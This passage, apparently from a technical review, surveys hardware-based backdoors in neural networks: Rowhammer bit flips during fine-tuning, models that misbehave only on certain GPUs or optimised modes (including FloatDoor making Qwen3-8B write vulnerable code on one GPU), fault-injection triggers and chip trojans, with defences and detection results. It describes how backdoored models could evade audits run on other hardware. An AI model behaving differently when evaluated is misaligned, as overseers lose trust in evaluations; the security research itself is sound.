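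Tol and colleagues therefore allowed only one flip per page. They planted a backdoor in a small image classifier, ResNet-20, by flipping 10 of its 2.2 million bits with Rowhammer. They report a success rate of over 92% and an accuracy of over 89% in the paper's abstract, but 94% and 91% in its introduction.

Hammering a page can also flip weak cells that the attacker didn't choose. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OneFlip on three DDR4 memory modules and counted these unwanted flips. On the worst module, OneFlip's success rate on ResNet-20 was 66.7%, and the model's accuracy was only 64.2%. Their own attack, ROBBIN, tests the combined effect of all the flips in a page before using that page. It succeeded about 90% of the time on all three modules.

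ROBBIN reduced the accuracy of the 32-bit ResNet-20 from about 90% to 85%, so it is less stealthy than that success rate suggests. The trigger also accounted for much of the attack's success. Even with clean weights, it fooled the 32-bit model 49% of the time and an 8-bit version 62% of the time.

Reloading the model removes all these backdoors. Roy and colleagues point out that an auditor who loads it from disk will therefore inspect a clean copy. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026), the attacker instead plants a lasting but dormant backdoor in advance, by poisoning the training data or editing the weights, and activates it with a temporary fault while the model is running.

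Li and colleagues suggest that OneFlip could leave a permanent backdoor if the attacker flipped the bit in the final stage of training.

### Why a model in training is harder to attack

In DeepVenom, the victim downloads a clean public model, replaces its last layer to suit a new task, and fine-tunes all the weights on clean data. The attacker knows the task and which public model the victim started from, and has 5% of the victim's data. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same machine and can roughly follow the victim's progress through side effects on the processor's shared cache, but can't see the victim's weights or training settings.

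Attacks on finished models need the exact weights, especially those in the last layer. During fine-tuning, the victim's last layer starts with random values that the attacker doesn't know. Cai and colleagues tested two earlier attacks by choosing bits on the attacker's own fine-tuned copy and flipping the same bits in the victim's model. On a vision transformer (ViT), an image model built from attention layers, both attacks succeeded more than 93% of the time on the attacker's copy but at most 2.2% of the time on the victim's model.

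The weights also keep changing during fine-tuning. A weak cell normally flips in only one direction, so a cell that turns 0 into 1 is useless if training has already set that bit to 1. In the two earlier attacks, only 51% to 60% of the intended flips were possible. Fine-tuning changes about half the mantissa bits, but it moves each weight so little that some exponent bits hardly ever change. DeepVenom flips low exponent bits of this kind from 0 to 1. Each flip multiplies the weight by 2, 4 or 16, which is enough to affect the model without wrecking it.

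Further fine-tuning can also weaken the backdoor. When Cai and colleagues attacked only once, the backdoor worked well at first, but by the end of fine-tuning its success rate had fallen to 51.5% on one model and 36.5% on another.

### Rehearsing on local copies

The attacker fine-tunes five copies of the public model, each with a different random last layer, to find flips that will work on weights it can't see. It looks in the second-to-last layer for neurons that respond more strongly to the target class than to other classes. It then searches for a trigger and a set of flips that make those neurons respond as they would to a real image of that class. The victim's last layer learns from clean data to associate that response with the target class, so the attacker doesn't need to know that layer's weights.

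The search estimates the effect of each flip by multiplying the change in the weight by the weight's gradient. It tests the most promising flips on all five copies and keeps those that strengthen the backdoor without harming accuracy. Using five copies instead of one raised the success rate on the victim's model by an average of 12%.

The attacker continues to train its copies and checks the backdoor every 100 steps. If the success rate has fallen below 97%, the attacker adds more flips and adjusts the trigger. This produces a schedule of flips, which the attacker follows on the victim's machine. For one model, the schedule had three rounds, with eight, two and one flips. The first round generally needed the most flips, and later rounds often needed only one or two.

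The attacker also has to flip bits in the stored copy of the weights. PyTorch, the training software in these experiments, calculates updates in a temporary area of memory that it resets at every step, so flips made there would not last.

### Results and assumptions

Cai and colleagues tested the attack on two desktop computers, one with DDR3 memory and the other with DDR4. More than 99% of the flips worked as intended. They used five combinations of model and dataset, and averaged the victim's results over ten fine-tuning runs for each combination.

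| Model | Images | Flips | Success with trigger alone | Success with trigger and flips | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 19 | 18.0% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| ResNet18 | Objects in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 15 | 46.6% | 97.8% | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| ResNet18 | House numbers (SVHN) | 11 | 53.5% | 95.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| ResNet50 | Satellite images (EuroSat) | 49 | 58.6% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 98.3% |
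| ViT | Objects in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 47 | 1.5% | 97.0% | 85.8% | 85.5% |

The average success rate was 97.8%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by an average of only 0.1 percentage points. As with ROBBIN, the trigger fooled some of the models about half the time even without the bit flips. The ViT result is the best evidence that the flips matter, since the trigger hardly worked on ViT without them.

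The attacker doesn't need precise timing. On VGG16, starting the attack at any point in the first 90% of fine-tuning changed the success rate by less than two percentage points. Starting at the very end worked less well because it left no time for the attack's later rounds.

The victim's training settings matter more. The average success rate fell to 85.5% when the victim used 2.5 times the usual learning rate. With a different optimizer and a high learning rate, the attack on the house-number model succeeded only 58.0% of the time, not much more often than the trigger alone did with the usual settings.

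The attack also depends on having enough of the victim's data. With 3% of the data, it still succeeded about 96% of the time on both models that Cai and colleagues tested. With 1%, the rate fell to 47.8% on ResNet18 and 40.2% on ViT.

The conference reviewers who accepted the paper questioned whether an attacker could often meet all these conditions. They also noted that the tests covered only fine-tuning on CPUs. Cai and colleagues reply that fine-tuning is light enough for people to do on CPUs. But both test machines were desktops. ECC memory is uncommon in desktops, as Li and colleagues note, while servers normally have it.

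### Variations by the same group

In an earlier study, *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory* (2022), Cai, Zhang and Yao flipped bits in activations instead of weights. As in FooBaR, the faults affected images of the target class throughout training. The attack succeeded 99.98% of the time on average, but the researchers modelled the faults in software.

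It would also need far more flips than DeepVenom. For VGG16, it made 64 flips in every batch of 64 images, so ten passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would require about 500,000 flips. The attack still worked with faults in only 10% of batches, but even that would require about 50,000 flips. DeepVenom probably needs so few flips because a changed weight carries over from one step to the next.

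The other variation, *WBP* by Cai, Zhang and colleagues, does not require the attacker to know the victim's task. The attacker chooses the bits before fine-tuning begins, using only the public model and 256 public images, then flips them during fine-tuning, one every 50 steps. The attack relies on the Rowhammer techniques from DeepVenom.

Without knowing the victim's classes, the attacker can't aim for a particular wrong answer. WBP instead makes the model's internal response to images with the trigger as different as possible from its response to ordinary ones. It measures the difference between the two groups as

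$$D^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)},$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are responses to ordinary images, $y$ and $y'$ are responses to images with the trigger, and $k$ measures how similar two responses are. The bars mean averages over many pairs. If the two groups are alike, the terms cancel and the difference is zero. Flips that increase $D$ push images with the trigger towards a wrong class, whatever the classes turn out to be.

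Across 24 combinations of model and task, WBP made the model misclassify 99.6% of images with the trigger, using about 50 flips on average. A version that removed the least useful flips needed about 26 and succeeded 99.3% of the time. When the victim trained four of the models for 50,000 steps instead of 5,000, the success rate was still 97.5%. Converting one model's weights to 8-bit numbers after fine-tuning barely changed the success rate. WBP needs less information than DeepVenom, and its backdoor seems to last at least as well, but the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the model gives.

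### Defences

Many existing defences inspect the training data or the downloaded model, but this doesn't help against DeepVenom because both are clean. Filtering the images later given to the model could reveal the trigger, though Cai and colleagues expect that an attacker could make it less conspicuous. They also tried further training on clean data, which reduced the attack's success rate by at most 1.3 percentage points. However, the extra training lasted only half as long as the original fine-tuning.

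One proposed defense limits every weight to the range of values that its layer had in the public model. This reduced DeepVenom's success rate to 17.7% on VGG16, about what the trigger achieves alone, and to 61.7% on ResNet18. But an attacker who knows about the limit can rehearse the attack with it in place. The success rate then returned to over 91% on both models, though the attack needed 52 flips instead of 19 on VGG16 and 46 instead of 15 on ResNet18.

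Cai and colleagues tested whether two programs that search finished models for backdoors could detect WBP. Neural Cleanse detected only 7.1% of the infected models. K-Arm flagged three of four models but misidentified what the backdoor did. Protecting the 1,000 most sensitive weights with stronger error correction or secure hardware was more effective, reducing WBP's success rate to 3.9% on ResNet18 and 1.8% on another model. On the other two models, it reduced the success rate by only about 30%.

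A check on the weights between updates might work better. DeepVenom's victim normally used a learning rate of 0.00002, and its optimizer, Adam, moves a weight by roughly that amount at each step. If a flip doubles a weight of 0.01, the jump is about 500 times as large. Altenbernd and colleagues' detector might miss it, because it measures the updates that Adam calculates, and a flip changes the stored weight directly. The check would have to compare the stored weights with a trusted copy or fingerprint from the end of the previous step. None of the three papers tests this.

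### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Pretraining a large model on accelerators with HBM differs from these experiments in several ways, and nobody appears to have tested the attack under those conditions.

| What the attack would need | Closest evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen flips in accelerator memory | Real flips on GDDR6 cards; DeepVenom on a GPU with flips made in software | Planting a backdoor during training with real GPU flips; any Rowhammer flip on an HBM training card |
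| A rehearsal that predicts the victim's weights | Fine-tuning from a known public model | Pretraining from random weights |
| Access to weights spread over many chips | Fine-tuning on one machine | Any distributed run |
| A backdoor that survives the rest of training | Up to 50,000 steps of fine-tuning | Pretraining followed by further training |
| A trigger that works in text | Image classifiers only | Language models |

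The GPU test used an Nvidia A40, which has GDDR6 memory. Cai and colleagues changed the weights directly in software, following the timetables they had prepared for the CPU attack. The success rates were within 1.4 percentage points of those on CPUs. This shows that the altered weights have the same effect when a GPU does the training, but not that an attacker can cause the flips in GPU memory.

The rehearsal may be the hardest part of DeepVenom to transfer to pretraining. DeepVenom works because the attacker and the victim start from the same public model and fine-tuning changes it only slightly. Pretraining starts from random weights and changes them greatly, so the neurons in the attacker's copies would probably develop differently from the victim's. To keep them similar, the attacker would need the victim's starting weights, training settings and data in the right order. Five full rehearsals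 would also take about five times as much compute as the run under attack.

An attacker could instead wait until late in pretraining, steal a checkpoint and rehearse only the remaining steps. The weights usually change more slowly by then, so the situation would be closer to fine-tuning. The backdoor would still have to survive the fine-tuning and safety training that normally follow.

Splitting the model over many chips creates another difficulty. If each chip has a full copy of the weights and the chips share only gradients, a flip stays in one copy. It enters the saved model only if the operator saves that copy, and comparing the copies would reveal it. If each chip instead updates its own share of the weights, it sends the altered value to the others, but the attacker has to reach the chip responsible for each chosen weight. Suppose that 49 chosen weights were scattered at random over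 1,000 chips. They would be on about

$$1000 \times \left(1 - 0.999^{49}\right) \approx 48$$

different chips. An attacker with access to only a few machines would have to find a backdoor that used only the weights stored there. Ersoy and colleagues planted one by changing only some of a language model's layers, but they altered more than 200 million weights rather than a few dozen bits.

A much smaller extension would be to repeat DeepVenom with real bit flips while fine-tuning an image classifier on a single GDDR6 card with ECC off. The attacker would have to get the targeted weights into the right memory cells on the GPU and flip them at suitable times without crashing the run.

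## Models that behave differently on different GPUs

An attacker who supplies the model can plant a backdoor without causing a hardware fault. Different types of GPU round the same sums slightly differently even when they work correctly, and the attacker can adjust the weights so that these differences change the model's answer. Möller and colleagues demonstrated this in January 2026 with image classifiers running on unmodified GPUs.

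They write the model as $f(x; h)$, a function of the input $x$ and the hardware $h$. For each image, the model calculates a score for every class and answers with the class that has the highest score. If $a$ is the right class and $b$ is the runner-up, the lead of the right class is

$$g(x; h) = f(x; h)_a - f(x; h)_b.$$

The attacker picks an image $\hat{x}$ and tries to make $g(\hat{x}; h_1)$ positive on one type of GPU and $g(\hat{x}; h_2)$ negative on another, so that the model gives a wrong answer only on the second. The type of GPU is the trigger, and the image contains no suspicious pattern.

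The attacker has to know which GPUs the victim uses and alter the model before the victim installs it, for example by uploading an altered copy to a public site. Möller and colleagues consider a company that develops on small GPUs and serves customers on larger ones. If a customer complains about a wrong answer, an engineer who repeats the request on a development machine will get the right one.

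### Bringing an image to a tie

In an unaltered model, the top class's lead over the second-highest class is usually far larger than any rounding difference between GPUs. If the right class leads by 3 points and changing the GPU lowers the lead by 0.00001, the answer stays the same. But if the attacker first reduces the lead to 0.000004, the same change makes it −0.000006 and the answer flips.

The attack therefore begins by training the model until the two highest scores for the chosen image are almost equal. The training penalizes changing the image's class on the first GPU or moving the weights far from their original values. This step needs only one GPU and ordinary gradient-based training.

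The attack then makes many slightly different versions of the model and runs each one on the image on both GPUs until one version gives two different answers. Gradients can't guide this search because rounding differences change in jumps. Some versions have the weights of neighbouring layers in a different order. This would leave the results unchanged in exact arithmetic, but it changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Other versions have a few flipped bits in their weights. The attack discards versions that lose too much accuracy, and repeats both steps if no version works.

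On a vision transformer (ViT), the near-tie alone succeeded in 56% of attempts. Adding weight reordering raised the success rate to 90%, adding bit flips instead raised it to 94%, and adding both raised it to 96%.

### Results on five GPU platforms

The experiments used five platforms. Four were Nvidia GPUs (the H100, A100, A40 and Quadro RTX 6000), and the fifth was an A100 partitioned with Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which lets several users share one card. For every pair of platforms, the researchers attacked ViT and two convolutional models, ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S, 100 times each, using a new randomly chosen photograph for each attempt.

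Reported success rates were above 94% for all GPU pairs but one, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The 94% figure is slightly too high, because it is the lowest average for any GPU across its four partners in FP32, and the published spread implies that some pairs did worse on ViT. In FP16 and BF16, nearly every attack succeeded.

The exception was ResNet on the ordinary and partitioned A100s. Möller and colleagues say the two gave bit-for-bit identical results, which left the attacker no difference to exploit. The averages for the 16-bit formats imply that two or three attacks in 100 worked even on this pair, so the match may not be perfect in every format. On the other two models, partitioning the card was enough to change the answer. A company could test such a model on a whole A100, then run it on a rented part of one and get a different result.

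The attacker can also aim for a wrong answer on one platform and the right answer on all the others. This is harder, especially on ViT:

| Platform with the wrong answer | ViT | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 64% | 99% | 94% |
| A100 | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| A100, partitioned | 93% | Not tested | 94% |
| A40 | 69% | 90% | 97% |
| Quadro RTX 6000 | 66% | 96% | 99% |

To find where the differences arose, the researchers ran the first few layers on one GPU, copied the intermediate result to another and finished the calculation there. In the convolutional models, the difference built up over many layers. In ViT, the first layer could contribute most of it, but on some pairs of GPUs that layer gave identical results and the attack still worked as often. Altering only the first layer succeeded in 95% of attempts, almost the same rate as altering the whole model. A defender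 therefore can't rule out the attack by inspecting only the layers where two GPUs give different results.

### Defences

Möller and colleagues tested four defences. Three of them change how the model runs, and fine-tuning changes the weights.

| Defence | Backdoors left on ViT | On ResNet-18 | On EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of fine-tuning on clean images | 5.98% | 0.34% | 0.00% |
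| Three steps of fine-tuning | 0.62% | 0.22% | 0.00% |
| Mixed precision (running an FP32 model partly in 16 bits) | About 25% | About 10% | About 20% |

Changing the batch size did not reliably disable the backdoors. Depending on the model and the GPUs, the share that still worked was close to 100%, 50%, 20% or zero.

Random noise in the image had little effect on the backdoors until it exceeded about 1,000 FP32 steps per value, after which they quickly failed. A thousand steps changes a value by roughly 0.01%, much less than the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. A defender might therefore be able to add enough noise to disable the backdoors without reducing accuracy, but would have to check this for each model.

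Calculating in FP32 from the start makes accidental disagreements rarer but doesn't prevent the attack, because an attacker who knows that the victim uses FP32 can bring the image closer to a tie.

### From a few images to any prompt

The January attack covered only image classifiers, and each altered model could misclassify only a few chosen images. The attack succeeded more than half the time with up to four images but became ineffective with five, because moving one image towards a tie can interfere with the others.

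*FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, June 2026) overcame both limits. It altered two language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, so that their behaviour depended on the hardware whatever the user typed. The attack trains two small sets of additional weights and merges them into the model. The first enlarges the natural rounding differences until a middle layer contains a clear signal of which hardware is running the model. The second uses this signal to choose between two kinds of answer. The attack leaves the earliest layers alone because changing them would also change the rounding differences the signal depends on.

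In one test, the model began each answer with an invisible character that identified the hardware. The character was correct 92% of the time in distinguishing an H200 from an H100, and 99% of the time for an H200 and an A100. Accuracy was 98% in distinguishing an H200 from a Google TPU and an Amazon server CPU.

Another test used programming tasks where it is easy to introduce a security flaw. The altered Qwen3-8B wrote vulnerable code in 49.0% of cases on an A100 and 15.7% on an H200, compared with 11.8% before the researchers added the second set of weights. Scores on two general tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than two percentage points, so an evaluator who used only an H200 would probably have noticed little.

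The researchers fixed the batch size at one, so their results don't show how well the signal would survive on a busy server. They also found that running the invisible-character model in FP32, or setting the smallest 10% of its weights to zero, reduced the share of prompts with the right character on both platforms from 100% to below 1%. Loose and colleagues warn that an attacker who expected these defences might be able to train around them, which the January results make plausible for FP32.

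The trigger can also be a change of software on the same GPU. A company may examine a model in a simple reference mode, then speed it up with optimisations that combine operations or use lower precision. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models backdoors that worked only when the model ran in an optimised mode and the text contained a trigger. Averaged over four tasks with two possible answers each, the attack succeeded 85.1% of the time with a common compiler and 95.4% with 8-bit numbers. The average fell to 55.3% when they moved the models built for the compiler to vLLM, a widely used inference program.

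### When a defence removes only the difference

A defence can make two platforms agree without making the model safe. Möller and colleagues count a backdoor as removed once both GPUs give the same answer, but both answers could be wrong. Similarly, a defence passes the invisible-character test if either platform produces the wrong character. A model that always behaved as if it were on the target platform would pass.

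Wang and colleagues measured the two modes separately and found that raising the numerical precision can make them behave almost identically, but mostly in the way the attacker wants. At higher precision, the share of triggered requests that got a harmless answer in the reference mode fell from 89.1% to 23.0%, while the attacker's answer still appeared 77.1% of the time in the optimised mode. This would make the backdoor easier to find in an audit, but it would harm anyone who raised the precision and skipped the audit.

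Fine-tuning the later layers on clean examples worked much better. It reduced the attack's success rate to 2% or less on every model and restored harmless answers in both modes. Loose and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, so its effect on backdoors that work with any prompt is unknown.

### Proofs that don't cover the deployed model

Szász and colleagues proved in 2025 that a verifier's guarantee can hold for a neural network in exact arithmetic and still fail for the network as deployed.

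Many verifiers calculate a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, rounding outwards so that the exact result always lies between them. If the deployed network adds the numbers in the same order as the verifier, and with the same precision and rounding, the limits cover its result too. If it can use any order, there are always some inputs for which the limits miss a possible result. In FP32, for example, neighbouring numbers just above $2^{24}$ are 2 apart, so

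$$1 + 1 + 2^{24} - 2^{24} = 2, \qquad 2^{24} + 1 + 1 - 2^{24} = 0,$$

when the chip adds from left to right. The calculation on the left involves no rounding, so a verifier that uses this order concludes that the result must be exactly 2. A chip that uses the other order returns 0.

Szász and colleagues built sums of this kind into a small handwritten-digit classifier so that an unexpected result would change its answers. They then tested ten configurations of eight verifiers.

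| What the network detected | Set-ups that missed the backdoor | Did it activate in tests? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit or 64-bit precision | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| Order of addition, easy version | 0 of 10 | Yes |
| Order of addition, harder version | 6 of 10 | Yes, in one of eight environments |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 10 of 10 | No |

One backdoored network classified 98.11% of digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The easy order detector caused a similar change on a single GPU when the batch size changed from 1 to 10. The hardest version exposes a gap in the proofs but isn't yet a working attack, because none of the tested environments added the numbers in an order that activated it.

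A verifier could close this gap if it were given the exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules of the deployed system, and if that system always used them. Deterministic kernels therefore help with verification as well as repeating a calculation. Without that information, a verifier would have to cover every possible order, which Szász and colleagues suspect takes too much computation in general.

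### Physical faults as triggers

An attacker who can get close to the chip can use a fault to activate a backdoor, rather than to plant one as in FooBaR. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) prepared models that give the attacker's chosen answer only when a particular internal value becomes unusually large, which hardly ever happens in normal use. An electromagnetic pulse or a brief voltage change at the right moment makes the value that large.

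The attack was demonstrated on real hardware, but the chip was an Arm Cortex-M4, a small processor for embedded devices, and the models classified small images.

| Images and place of the fault | Electromagnetic pulses that caused the intended fault | Voltage glitches that caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, input pixel | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| Digits, first convolutional layer | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| Digits, second convolutional layer | 17.8% | 100.0% |
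| Objects (CIFAR-10), second convolutional layer | 5.8% | 100.0% |

Every intended fault activated the backdoor. The attacker can also keep trying, because a failed attempt usually leaves the answer unchanged or restarts the chip.

Common backdoor detectors did badly when the trigger was deep inside the network, because most of them look for a pattern in the input. All four detectors tested found the backdoor in the digit model when the fault changed an input pixel. Only one found it when the fault changed the second layer, and none did so in the CIFAR-10 model.

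A more effective defense was to repeat the vulnerable operation with different random offsets and compare the results. When Hommes and colleagues protected the copying of the input this way, none of 500 pulses activated the backdoor. However, two well-timed faults could defeat the check, and protecting one multiplication instruction would require ten instructions.

The attack would be harder to carry out on a data-centre GPU. The researchers used signals they had added to the device's program to time the fault, and their target was a small processor that handles instructions one after another, whereas a GPU runs thousands of calculations at once. An insider would also need to be near the machine whenever the backdoor was meant to work.

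### What an audit has to match

A test on one type of GPU gives evidence about $f(x; h)$ only for that $h$. An auditor who wants to know how a model will behave in deployment should test it on the type of GPU the operator will use, with the same partitioning (if any), software, number format and range of batch sizes. If the operator later changes any of these, the earlier results may no longer apply.

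Testing on matching hardware would probably expose a backdoor like the one in Qwen3-8B. On 50 programming tasks like those Loose and colleagues used, the altered model would write vulnerable code about 25 times on the A100 and eight times on the H200. A backdoor that affects only one image is much harder to find. If the attacker chose one of a million possible images, a test of 10,000 drawn at random would include it only 1% of the time.

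An engineer investigating a particular wrong answer has a better chance of detecting the attack. The January method requires the two highest scores to be almost equal, so an engineer who looks at the scores as well as the answer should see the near-tie on any of the GPUs. A near-tie can occur naturally, but it would be suspicious if the original model had classified the same image with confidence. Möller and colleagues did not test this check.

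The developer could also be the attacker. If it knew which hardware its evaluators used, it could, in principle, train a model to behave well on that hardware and differently elsewhere. Evaluators could make this harder by choosing the hardware themselves, or by running the same prompts on several platforms and investigating consistent differences in behaviour rather than an occasional changed word.

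## Altered circuits and chip inspection

An attacker can interfere with an AI model by altering the chip it runs on, without altering the model itself. A hardware trojan usually has a trigger that activates it and a payload that does the damage. The trigger can be a particular input, a count of operations or a signal from the attacker. The payload can change a result, leak data or shut down the chip. According to *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, the US Department of Defense first discussed such trojans publicly in 2005. Clements and Lao were among the first to design them for AI, in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018).

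Someone could introduce a trojan at several stages:

| Stage | Who could do it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | The designer, or a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks | Add circuits |
| Conversion of the design into a layout | Anyone who controls the design software | Add circuits that the designer never sees |
| Transfer to the foundry | Anyone who intercepts the files | Add or replace small parts of the layout |
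| Manufacture | The foundry, or one employee with access to the files | The same, or change the silicon itself |
| Packaging | The company that mounts the dies | Substitute a different die or memory stack |

Comparing a chip with its design files can reveal circuits that a foundry changed, but not a trojan that the designer added, because the trojan is also in the files.

### A trojan that replaces weights

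Whoever adds a trojan to an accelerator usually doesn't know which model the chip will run. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, got around this with a trojan that the attacker programs later. The attack has four stages:

1. Before or during manufacture, the attacker adds a circuit that can replace weights but doesn't yet contain any replacements.
2. Once the chip is in use, the attacker obtains a copy of the model and works out which weights to change.
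3. The attacker loads the new values into the trojan, for example through a software update or while a car is in a workshop.
4. When the model runs, the trojan substitutes these values for the originals. It does nothing when the chip runs any other model.

The researchers put the trojan in a commercial accelerator design, the Xilinx DPU, and ran it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The accelerator is too small to hold a whole model, so it loads the weights from main memory in pieces. The trojan identifies the target pieces by their memory addresses and replaces the values before the calculation begins.

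Because the trojan has little storage, the backdoor must change as few weights as possible. The target was a traffic-sign classifier, and the attacker wanted it to read a stop sign as "right of way" when the sign carried a square patch. Using 30 photographs of stop signs that they took themselves, the researchers looked for a change $\delta$ to the last layer's weights $\theta$ that minimised

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta + \delta) + L_{\text{patch}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda \sum_i |\delta_i|.$$

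The first term is the error on ordinary stop signs, and the second measures how far the model is from outputting "right of way" when the patch is present. The third term penalises all changes and pushes most of them towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

A different penalty, which counted only the number of changed weights, needed just two changes but made them very large. This caused a problem when the researchers converted the model to the 8-bit numbers that the accelerator uses. The conversion divides the range between the smallest weight $\alpha$ and the largest weight $\beta$ into steps of

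$$s = \frac{\beta - \alpha}{2^8 - 1}.$$

One very large weight makes every quantization step wider, so the other weights also get different 8-bit values. Conversion therefore turned the two changes into 43,739, far too many for the trojan to store. With the penalty on size, seven changes were enough for a 90% success rate before conversion, and the number of changes was still seven afterwards.

On the real accelerator, the attack needed more changes and worked less often. With 30 altered weights and a patch covering 6.25% of the image, it succeeded 78.15% of the time. The success rate levelled off at around 83% beyond about 40 weights. Accuracy on ordinary images was about 94%, the same as for the clean 8-bit model. The trojan added 0.24% to the accelerator's circuitry and no running time. Warnecke and colleagues describe the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but this seems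 to be the share of the last layer's roughly 44,000 weights, not of the millions in the whole network.

Checks of the model and software can't detect this attack because the trojan never changes the model file or the weights in main memory. A cryptographic fingerprint of either still matches the original, and a backdoor scanner examines only clean weights. Firmware attestation doesn't help either, because the trojan is in the circuits.

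The owner could compare the accelerator's answers with those of the same 8-bit model running in software. Warnecke and colleagues expect that this would require many comparisons and still wouldn't identify the patch. Comparing the scores for every class, which they did not test, might work better than comparing only the final answers, because the trojan replaces the weights for every image, not just those with the patch. Rounding differences would be less of a problem than on GPUs because adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order.

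In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, a co-author of HAMLOCK recommends examining the manufactured silicon and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs. Warnecke and colleagues warn that such monitoring takes so much extra work that it defeats the purpose of an accelerator. They suggest changing the order in which the weights arrive, which would stop the trojan from finding the weights it targets but would not remove it from the chip.

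*Evil from Within* covers only inference. The researchers also loaded the replacement values by reconfiguring the FPGA, whereas a chip with fixed circuits would need a hidden way to receive them. They argue that the attack would work on Google's TPU because its architecture is similar, but they did not test this.

### Other prototypes, and none for training

In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) put a trojan in FINN, open-source design software that converts a trained model into an FPGA circuit. Their altered version added a counter to the circuit for the last layer. In the most damaging configuration, the trojan activated at the fifth image and then forced every answer into one class. On a real FPGA board, this reduced accuracy from 92.96% to 10.12% on handwritten digits and from 84.19% to 10.00% on CIFAR-10, while the circuit ran at close to its normal speed. FINN's own checks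 missed the trojan because they use one image and reset the circuit each time, so the counter never reached five. A test with a few images in a row would have exposed this version, but an attacker could set the trigger count much higher.

*Tiny Changes, Big Drops* describes six trojans that gradually damage a small image classifier on an FPGA. The most damaging one reduced the classifier's accuracy to 15.2%. The trojans increased the amount of logic by at most about 0.30%.

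The ageing attack in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* needs no additional circuits. Swapping two inputs of a full adder, which adds three bits, does not change the result but puts different transistors under electrical stress. In simulations, four years of the resulting wear reduced inference accuracy by an average of 51% for convolutional models and 14% for transformers.

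No published prototype appears to alter the arithmetic of training or to put a trojan in a data-centre GPU. Surveys such as *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) list trojans among the main threats to AI accelerators, and there have been public allegations about real products, but neither demonstrates an attack on training.

Warnecke and colleagues' trojan wouldn't transfer directly to training, because the weights change at every step and the replacement weights it stores would soon be out of date. A counter that occasionally corrupts a result would be easier to adapt. Its effects might resemble those of the permanent defects that Tyagi and colleagues simulated in an H100. Most of their training runs survived those defects.

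### Functional tests and power measurements

Manufacturers test chips by supplying inputs and checking the outputs. This works badly against a trojan with a rare trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, a machine that tried a billion random values a second would need an average of

$$\frac{2^{64}}{10^9} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{10} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 585 years, to find it. The ageing attack would pass such tests too.

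Another method compares a chip's power use with that of a clean chip. Sarker and Dofe, in *Unsupervised Detection of Ring-Oscillator Hardware Trojans via Autoencoder Power Analysis*, collected 20,000 power measurements from clean encryption circuits on FPGAs and 20,000 from circuits with a trojan. They trained a neural network to reproduce the clean measurements. It made much larger errors on the trojan measurements, which let them tell the two groups apart. But their trojan was a ring oscillator, a loop that switches continuously while active and therefore uses power. *Robust Hardware Trojan Detection Leveraging Dual Domain Features* notes that trojans often stay dormant during standard tests and barely affect a chip's power use, timing or area.

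Such small differences would be even harder to measure on a training chip. In *FINN-Tro*, the trojans changed the FPGA's power use, normally 1.6 to 2.1 watts, by no more than 9 milliwatts. That is about one part in 78,000 of the 700 watts an H100 can draw. Manufacturing variation also makes clean chips differ from each other. If every chip from a factory has the trojan, the tester has no clean chip for comparison.

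### Comparing chips with their design files

Imaging can reveal a trojan whether or not it is active. Puschner and colleagues tested this in 2023 on four chips, one each from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations. The chips were made up of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation such as AND or NOT.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test in which part of a team altered the design files because the chips had already been made. For each chip, they made four changes that looked as if the foundry had added a cell and six that looked as if it had replaced one. The rest of the team, who didn't know where the changes were, removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and used software to compare every cell with the files.

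| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

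The software found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for people to check by hand. Dust caused some of the errors. According to Ruhr University Bochum, one speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. The researchers hoped that cleaner images and better software would catch the three missed changes.

### Cells that look the same

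Better images alone won't solve the problem, because some cells with different functions look the same. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the 2023 images and compared the positions of the vias, vertical connections that appear as bright dots. They scored each pair of cells by

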